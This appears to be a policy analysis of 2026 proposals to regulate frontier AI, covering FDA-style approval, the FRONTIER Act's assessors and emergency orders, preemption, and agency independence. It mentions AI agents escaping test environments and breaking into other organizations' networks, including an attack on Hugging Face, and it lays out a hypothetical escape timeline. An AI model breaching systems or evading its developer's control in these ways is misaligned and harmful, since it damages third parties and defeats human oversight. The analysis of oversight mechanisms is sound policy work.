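A lenient test has a 75% chance of catching the dangerous model and wrongly rejects two safe ones. The safe models lose 20 months to ordinary review and 10 months to mistaken rejections, at a total cost of $12 billion. A strict test has a 90% chance of catching the dangerous model but wrongly rejects eight safe ones, which raises the total delay to 60 months and the cost to $24 billion. The value of either test depends on how much damage the dangerous model would do.

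| Damage if the dangerous model gets out | Expected net gain from the lenient test | Expected net gain from the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | –$4.5 billion | –$15 billion |
| $50 billion | $25.5 billion | $21 billion |
| $200 billion | $138 billion | $156 billion |

If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the public would be better off with no review. The lenient test breaks even at $16 billion, and the strict test is better than the lenient one above $80 billion. People who disagree about approval may therefore agree about how well the tests work and differ only about how bad a catastrophe would be. Carpenter and Ezell's point about uncertainty weakens this kind of calculation, because nobody knows whether one model in 21 is dangerous or one in 2,000.

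### What delay has cost in medicine

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the second error in 1973. He found that new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He saw little evidence that drugs introduced after the law worked better than earlier ones, and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them.

Critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that many of the drugs that no longer reached the market might have had little medical value. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law probably caused a large part of the American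 decline, but something else was reducing output in both countries.

Other researchers measured how many years longer American patients waited for drugs than Europeans did. Beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, became the standard example. The Out of Control newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses them to argue against requiring approval for AI, noting that the FDA approved propranolol three years after it became available in Europe. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to such delays but cites no study.

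The history of another beta blocker, practolol, is less favorable to the critics. William Wardell, a leading critic of the FDA's delays, estimated that the drug could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors in Britain, where it was already in use, discovered that it could seriously damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Caution about beta blockers as a class probably led to deaths, but it also protected Americans from the eye damage practolol could cause.

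Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and worked to shorter deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. That is strong evidence that approvals had been too slow. But in the same year, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012. An AI agency with a 30-day deadline might face the same pressure to approve a model before it had finished examining it.

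Americans generally no longer wait for drugs that Europeans already have. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that the FDA completed its first reviews faster than the European and Canadian regulators did between 2001 and 2010. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the usual statistical standard for approving drugs is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and slightly too lenient for some less deadly conditions. The equivalent for AI would be a strict review for models that could cause a catastrophe and a quick one for the rest.

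The newsletter essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model may last commercially. Most of the drug's development time goes to research and trials, not to the FDA's review. Even so, a review of 6 to 10 months could take up more than half of a model's commercial life. Delay could also leave hospitals and banks without a tool that finds weaknesses in their software, while criminals used a foreign model to look for the same weaknesses.

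### The White House and the "FDA for AI"

The comparison with the FDA became a political issue in 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which future models would come out only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). He thought the testing would probably extend to every AI company.

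Other officials were already retreating from this idea. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down the remark inside the administration, according to Görgen (2026) in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft, which leaked, would have made the review voluntary and given the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

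Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen, citing the Washington Post, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him in the preceding hours. Görgen considers the "blocker" description unfair because the order would not have required any developer to submit a model.

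Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," whom the government helps choose.

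Under the order, the 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. Many news reports instead described the period as a review before public release. Like the FDA's practice of letting some very ill patients take a drug before its approval, the order gives early access to those with the greatest need, in this case operators of critical infrastructure. This could reduce the harm from delay, but it also gives officials influence over who benefits. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use this influence against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports.

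The order differs from FDA approval in almost every other respect. Developers may decline to take part, and the order doesn't let the government refuse release even if a participating developer's model does badly in the tests. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. The order also keeps the draft's clause against mandatory licensing, though an executive order doesn't limit what Congress may enact.

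Even a voluntary review may become hard to refuse. Security executives quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) said that customers, especially government agencies, might come to expect it. One warned against treating a completed review as a guarantee of safety.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The German broadcaster DW reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after working with Anthropic on the models' security. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before the model's wider release on July 9.

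For about two and a half weeks, federal officials kept a frontier model off the market without a licensing law. When the FDA refuses a drug, it has to follow a statute, and the company can challenge the decision in court. Anthropic, by contrast, had no published safety standard to meet and no fixed date for a decision. The delay and arbitrary power that critics of approval often object to are possible without an approval system, and a good statute might reduce them.

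On July 3, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He was describing the administration's policy on formal licensing, but its interventions the previous month had already shown that it was willing to delay particular models.

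The administration had finished its framework for the voluntary reviews by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. They did not plan to publish it, and companies outside the process would not see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some critics add that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules (see Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

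There are good reasons to keep some of the tests classified, since a detailed cyber benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the confidentiality rules or the procedure for settling disagreements. The FDA protects trade secrets too, but it publishes its general requirements and much of its reasoning about the drugs it approves. Görgen also objects to using the NSA as the examiner. Unlike the FDA, a civilian agency that answers to the public, the NSA works in secret and exists to protect national security, so its tests may not cover other harms to users.

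The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration then turned to the voluntary accord of September 29. At a meeting on December 3, the six signatories agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). By January 31, 2027, they are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. These commitments may produce useful evidence, but no official can block a model's release if a company misses a deadline.

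### Harm before release

Approval at release, like a deployment license, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed its own models had broken into other organizations three times, and Anadolu Agency traced those breaches to misconfigured evaluations. None of these incidents depended on a developer releasing a new model.

If half of the damage from the dangerous model in the hypothetical example occurred before release, the lenient test could prevent at most the other half. It would then pay for itself only if the total damage exceeded $32 billion, twice the earlier figure. A strict rule at release might also make internal use more attractive, because a developer waiting for approval could keep using the model for its own research.

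The FDA can stop a drug's first human trial, well before the company seeks approval to sell it, because that trial is when the drug can first hurt someone outside the laboratory. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is when it gets access to the internet or to computers that the company needs to keep secure. A law that required approval only for release would omit this earlier stage, which is the one most relevant to the incidents of 2026.

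*Certified Safe* proposes requiring authorization even earlier, before training. It still lists unsanctioned internal deployment as one of the main difficulties, because a company could use a finished model privately without telling anyone. It therefore recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger legal protections for employees who report violations. Inspectors would also need access to the developer's records and computers.

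Frontier developers run too many experiments for officials to approve each one. The FDA, which has a similar problem, lets a company run a series of trials under one application and amend it when its plans change. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's containment plan once, inspect the test environment, and require a new application only when a model became much more capable or gained access to new systems. Under the September accord, the companies' controls are supposed to cover training as well as deployment, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). However, the companies would write those controls themselves and could begin a dangerous test before an outside auditor had reviewed them.

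## Placing the regulator inside the Commerce Department

No official supervises the outside auditors that the six companies are to hire under the September accord. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would put private assessors under a small office in the Commerce Department. The office would write the rules and license the assessors, who would do most of the inspection. Congress set up a similar arrangement in 2002, when it created a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies. The government would need far fewer AI specialists than under the Center for AI Policy's permit system, because officials would mostly check the assessors' work instead of examining every model.

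### Three tiers of developer

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of those four, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said the bill would focus on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

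The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. The introduced text misprints this number as 10 × 26, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the intended figure. Each tier of developer has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

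| Tier | Revenue and spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
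| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A startup that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned $20 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even if its model were as capable as any in the world. The new official in charge, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

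### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer's framework would explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects its weights and responds to incidents. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements, and existing developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, and the company would publish a redacted copy of the audit. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

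Large developers would also have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. A private company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Registration is weaker than a license because the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a company that files an accurate statement and pays the fee.

A developer of any size would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights and, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, any loss of control. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," but the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. OpenAI's report would have been due by July 23,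 three days after it identified its own agents as the likely source.

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, cited a model's escape from its test environment that week as the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept secret. The bill requires notice of an escape but sets no specific standard for preventing one. In August, another cosponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add language on containing models and to get a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

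In an incident report, the developer must give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though the under secretary could require more by regulation. The bill gives officials no general power to subpoena documents or question employees, so those investigating a smaller developer would depend heavily on what it chose to tell them.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an engineer who knew that her company was ignoring its framework would have no designated channel unless an incident had already happened. The bill also wouldn't protect her from being fired for reporting an incident.

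### What an IVO would do

The yearly audit checks whether a company kept its promises, while an IVO would judge whether those promises are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would decide whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

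That standard could permit a lot of risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $60 billion in benefits and estimates a 5% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. At 7%, the expected loss is $70 billion and the model fails. Carpenter and Ezell's point about unknown probabilities suggests that two competent assessors could easily differ by more than two percentage points on the probability of an event that has never happened. The under secretary could reduce the disagreement by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

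To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods current. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, the IVO could keep its license if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

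The developer would hire its own IVO, which creates obvious conflicts of interest, and would give it access to staff, computer systems and unredacted records. The IVO would report simultaneously to the developer and the under secretary at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The under secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

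If an IVO found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This referral is the bill's only mandatory route to an emergency order, and it applies only to very large developers.

IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the job, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also protect careless assessors, whose main incentive to do good work would be the risk of losing their licenses.

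Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues that competing assessors can adapt faster than fixed rules. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants the assessors to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but the immunity clause makes that harder. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment values outside evaluation as a quick way to learn about developers' internal use of models, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

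Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose American AI Security Act would give the reviews to the NSA, doubts that outside organizations could replace government testers. He says these organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances, MeriTalk reports. Clearances matter most for nuclear and biological weapons, where an assessor may need classified information to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract work to specialists, but it wouldn't give those specialists clearances.

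Building capacity would take time. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year after the first one with room for clients gets its license. Even if the office met its deadline, the bill might not require an assessment until about 18 months after enactment.

### The emergency order

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the training, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The danger must be present or impending, with a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be involved in a particular way, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

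The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing, where the department would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary must lift an order as soon as the risk passes or the developer meets the conditions stated in it.

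A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

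If a very large developer discovers that an agent has left its test environment and entered another company's network, but nobody is in immediate physical danger, the 24-hour duty to call law enforcement doesn't apply.

| Day | What happens | Time limits in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer learns that the agent escaped | It must report by day 3 |
| 3 | The developer reports a loss of control to the under secretary | None for the under secretary's review |
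| 6 | The IVO concludes that the model could shut down a power grid and that the developer can't contain it | The IVO must refer the matter by day 9 |
| 8 | The IVO refers the matter to the secretary | None for the secretary's response |
| 9 | The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault | None |
| 11 | The secretary serves a provisional order that suspends all use of the model | The order lapses by day 56, and Congress must have a copy by day 14 |
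| 16 | The developer asks for a hearing | The last day to ask is day 21, and the secretary must decide by day 46 |
| 41 | The secretary upholds the order after the hearing | The provisional order now lapses on day 48 |
| 44 | The secretary issues a final order | It lapses on day 134 |
| 50 | The developer sues | The court must set a schedule by day 60 |
| 90 | The developer installs better containment and applies to have the order lifted | The secretary must answer by day 104 |
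| 102 | The secretary rescinds the order | Congress must have notice by day 109 |

The order keeps the model out of use for 91 days. The developer could lawfully keep running it for the 11 days between the escape and the order, because the bill doesn't require a company to stop while officials decide what to do. The secretary could have acted sooner, on the incident report alone, but would have needed staff who could recognize the danger without the IVO's help.

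The deadlines also put pressure on the department. If it let the provisional order lapse on day 48 without issuing a final one, it couldn't impose another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

Any federal official, including the president, would have to use this procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement looks like a response to the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Lawmakers of both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for those controls, and a legal technology company had sued over them, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The requirement would make similar controls harder to impose, but an administration could still say that it was acting for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government. The developer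 would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

### An office created in a definition

Critics soon noticed that the July bill creates its regulator in one line of its definitions, which provides only that the secretary of commerce shall appoint the under secretary. The bill does not set up an office, give the official a fixed term, or provide the money and hiring powers that a new office would need. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. The new under secretary would have to write several sets of regulations within 180 days, then license IVOs and review every incident report from a developer.

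The June draft would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*). The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. Roll Call reported that H.R. 9363, the separate bill to write the center into law, is also Obernolte's.

If Congress passed both bills, the department would have its testers in one office and its regulatory authority in another. The two offices might also find it hard to work together, since H.R. 9363 restricts regulators' use of information that developers give the center. A dangerous result from a voluntary test could therefore be of little use to the under secretary. Congress could avoid this by exempting evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk from this restriction.

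### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The outline effectively concedes the criticism about the one-line office by calling for an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Confirmation would give the official more standing and let senators question the candidate in public. It would also let a hostile Senate leave the job empty, as Republicans did at first with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

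The outline would add corrective orders, which fill a large gap in the July text. Under that text, a developer has to answer an IVO's recommendations but has no express duty to follow them. If an IVO recommended stronger protection for a model's weights, the developer could refuse without clearly breaking the law, as long as it filed its response on time and was honest about its refusal. The secretary couldn't issue an emergency order unless catastrophe was imminent. A corrective order would let officials require the stronger protection before then.

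The government would also assign evaluators to developers, so a company couldn't pick the assessor it expected to be most lenient. According to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. The revision is stricter for developers in almost every respect, but Politico reported that Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, hadn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

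| Issue | July 23 bill | November 19 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary | An assistant secretary confirmed by the Senate |
| Weak safeguards without an imminent catastrophe | The IVO recommends a repair | The government can order a repair |
| Choice of assessor | The developer hires a licensed IVO | The government assigns the evaluator |
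| State laws on the same subjects | Federal law displaces them | Stronger state laws survive |

Lau and colleagues report that in the same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It is separate from Senator Warner's July bill of the same name, which mainly concerns AI-generated sexual images. Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with George Whitesides (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R). The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to assess incidents as they happen.

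### What would happen to state laws

For three years, the June draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have displaced, for example, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption, warning that the industry would use it in court to attack state protections.

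The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers less but has no expiration date. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The California law on training data would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

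Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But California might argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53, which was already in force, while a developer would counter with the sponsors' summary and the bill's ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

The bill also doesn't delay preemption, so California could lose its incident reports on the day the president signed it, up to six months before the Commerce Department had to have a system for receiving such reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked for state laws to remain in place until their federal replacements are ready. In return for preemption, the bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for federal penalties.

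Federal proposals differ on whether states could have a law like Utah's proposed HB 286. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers and let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar the core of such a law, except for its child protections. Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws stand.

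Developers prefer a single national rule because they release the same model in every state. A federal minimum that states may exceed wouldn't give them one, and courts would have to decide which law is stronger. HB 286 gave developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but it also gave whistleblowers rights that the FRONTIER Act lacks. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

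### Compared with a stand-alone agency

The Commerce Department already has lawyers, a secretary with direct access to the president and a bureau that enforces export controls. A new office there could probably issue its first rules sooner than a new agency, and private assessors could supply expertise that the government would otherwise have to recruit. The emergency power isn't limited to very large developers and extends to internal use, so it covers some dangers that a system of approving models at release would miss.

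In exchange, officials would give up routine control over releases. A developer could release a new model after publishing its report, even if its IVO objected, unless the model threatened an imminent catastrophe. Corrective orders might restore some of that control, but the government would still act only after finding a problem, whereas a licensing agency can withhold permission until a developer shows that its safeguards work.

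The regulator would also report to a secretary whose department promotes American industry. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary about an emergency order but could refuse to issue one even if the under secretary recommended it. The department's handling of chip exports suggests how promoting and regulating the same companies could conflict. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events doesn't prove that the lawyers changed the outcome. But companies that the department wants to succeed would similarly contact the officials who regulate frontier developers.

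Congress could later move the office out of the department. But by then much of the expertise would be in the IVOs, so the new agency would inherit rules and reports but few people who had examined a frontier model themselves.

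## Making the agency independent and its orders lawful

Moving the AI office out of the Commerce Department would free it from the commerce secretary's control, but not from the president's. People who called for an independent AI regulator in 2023 could assume that Congress could create a commission whose members the president could not fire over a disagreement. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners in this way. The Court's reasoning would apply to almost any agency that licenses AI developers.

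### Three legal forms

An independent commission has several members, usually five, who serve staggered terms and decide by vote. A single-headed agency is led by one administrator or secretary, as in the Center for AI Policy's model bill and Sanders and Casar's Department of Artificial Intelligence. An office within a department, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, reports to a secretary who also has other responsibilities.

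| | Independent commission | Single-headed agency or department | Office within a department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent | The secretary or the president, depending on the statute |
| Who can remove them | Almost certainly the president, for any reason | The president, for any reason | Usually the secretary, and perhaps the president directly |
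| Who controls the budget | Congress, usually after a White House request | Congress, usually after a White House request | Congress, after the secretary and the White House set the request |
| Who controls the rules | A majority of the members, with White House review since 2025 | The head, with White House review | The secretary, with White House review |
| How fast it can act | Slowly, because members must meet and vote | Quickly, on one signature | Quickly, if the secretary agrees |

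The difference in speed matters most in an emergency. A commission must normally give a week's public notice of a meeting, though its members can vote to shorten the notice period. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, a single administrator could sign an order within hours. Congress could give a commission's chair the same power for a few days, until the other members could vote.

Presidents have reviewed departments' major draft rules since 1981, but they mostly exempted commissions until February 2025, when Trump ordered commissions to submit their drafts too. Congress can protect an agency's budget by giving the agency its own income, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve. But this protection is of little use if the agency's head doesn't want the money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had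 chosen, told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next payment.

Two Senate bills in 2023 each proposed a commission. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act, which he revised that May to cover AI, would create a five-member body to regulate large online platforms. A council of outside experts would propose technical standards, which the commission could turn into binding rules. Senator Peter Welch said at Altman's hearing that an agency was essential, and he joined the bill two days later.

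Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. Their commission would license the largest platforms and could revoke a license for repeated, serious lawbreaking. Like the commission in Bennet's bill, it would have five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. Neither bill became law. Both mainly concern platforms, so a drafter who borrowed from them would have to add powers over training and internal testing.

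### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but mentions removing them only by impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make the president get the Senate's consent before firing a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress limit the president's power to fire members of the FTC. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a commissioner who disagreed with his policies. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive branch.

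For 90 years, Congress relied on that decision to give commissions some independence from the White House. The Court began to narrow it in 2010, when it struck down the two layers of protection from removal for members of the board that inspects accounting firms. The FRONTIER Act's system of private assessors resembles that board. The Court then ended removal protection for the single heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021.

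*Slaughter* began in March 2025, when Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that their dismissal letters cited no misconduct, only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities." The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who use it.

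Chief Justice Roberts argued that the power to remove officials keeps them accountable to the president, and the president to the voters. That argument has some force for AI, since a regulator that can shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users should answer to someone the public elects. Justice Sotomayor answered in her dissent that the decision upsets practice dating back to 1887, and that the founders' generation disagreed about removal. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

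### What is left of the independent commission

The majority counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing in the government's name as executive power, though it did not define the term completely. An AI licensing commission would do all three and would have no history like the Federal Reserve's, so a court would almost certainly let the president dismiss its members.

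Congress can probably still protect the leaders of a body that only gives advice from dismissal, such as the robotics commission Ryan Calo proposed in 2014. The majority said that Congress may also set up independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A laboratory that tested frontier models and reported to Congress might qualify. Its leaders could publish an alarming result without fear of dismissal, but they could not order a developer to do anything.

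The Court left open whether the president can directly fire lower officials whom a department head appoints. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would probably be one of these officials, but the July text doesn't protect the under secretary from being fired either way. The Congressional Research Service says the decision may also affect judges who hear cases inside agencies, and even ordinary civil servants. Those judges could include the "AI Judges" in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

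A commission still involves several people in each decision. Congress can require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present, or a supermajority vote, which would force the president's party to win the vote of at least one minority-party member.

Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four members for a quorum, and the president fires the two from the other party. The remaining three cannot act until the Senate confirms a replacement. If developers need a license before they release a model, nobody can release one in the meantime, which could paralyze the industry. If the commission can only order developers to stop, the quorum rule protects them, because they are free to go ahead until it can act again. An exception for short emergency orders would reduce the danger of leaving developers unchecked, but it would give some unilateral power back to the chair.

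Congress also has to consider how it would take back a power it grants. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that a president would probably veto a bill reducing the powers of agencies he now controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. An expiry date avoids this problem, because the power ends unless Congress renews it.

### Four limits on what the agency can do

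Developers can challenge the agency's decisions as well as its structure. *Slaughter* extends a line of rulings that constrain regulators, as Accounting Today notes. Several of the earlier rulings affect how Congress should write an AI law.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The FRONTIER Act, for example, doesn't define "loss of control." Suppose the under secretary decides that the term covers an agent that opens one file outside its assigned folder, and a developer that didn't report such an event objects. Before 2024, a court would probably have upheld that reading if it was reasonable. Now the judge must decide what the term means, though the judge may give weight to the under secretary's expertise. Congress can restore much of the agency's flexibility by expressly telling it to define the term. The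 judge would then decide only whether the definition stayed within the limits Congress set and whether the agency had good reasons for it.

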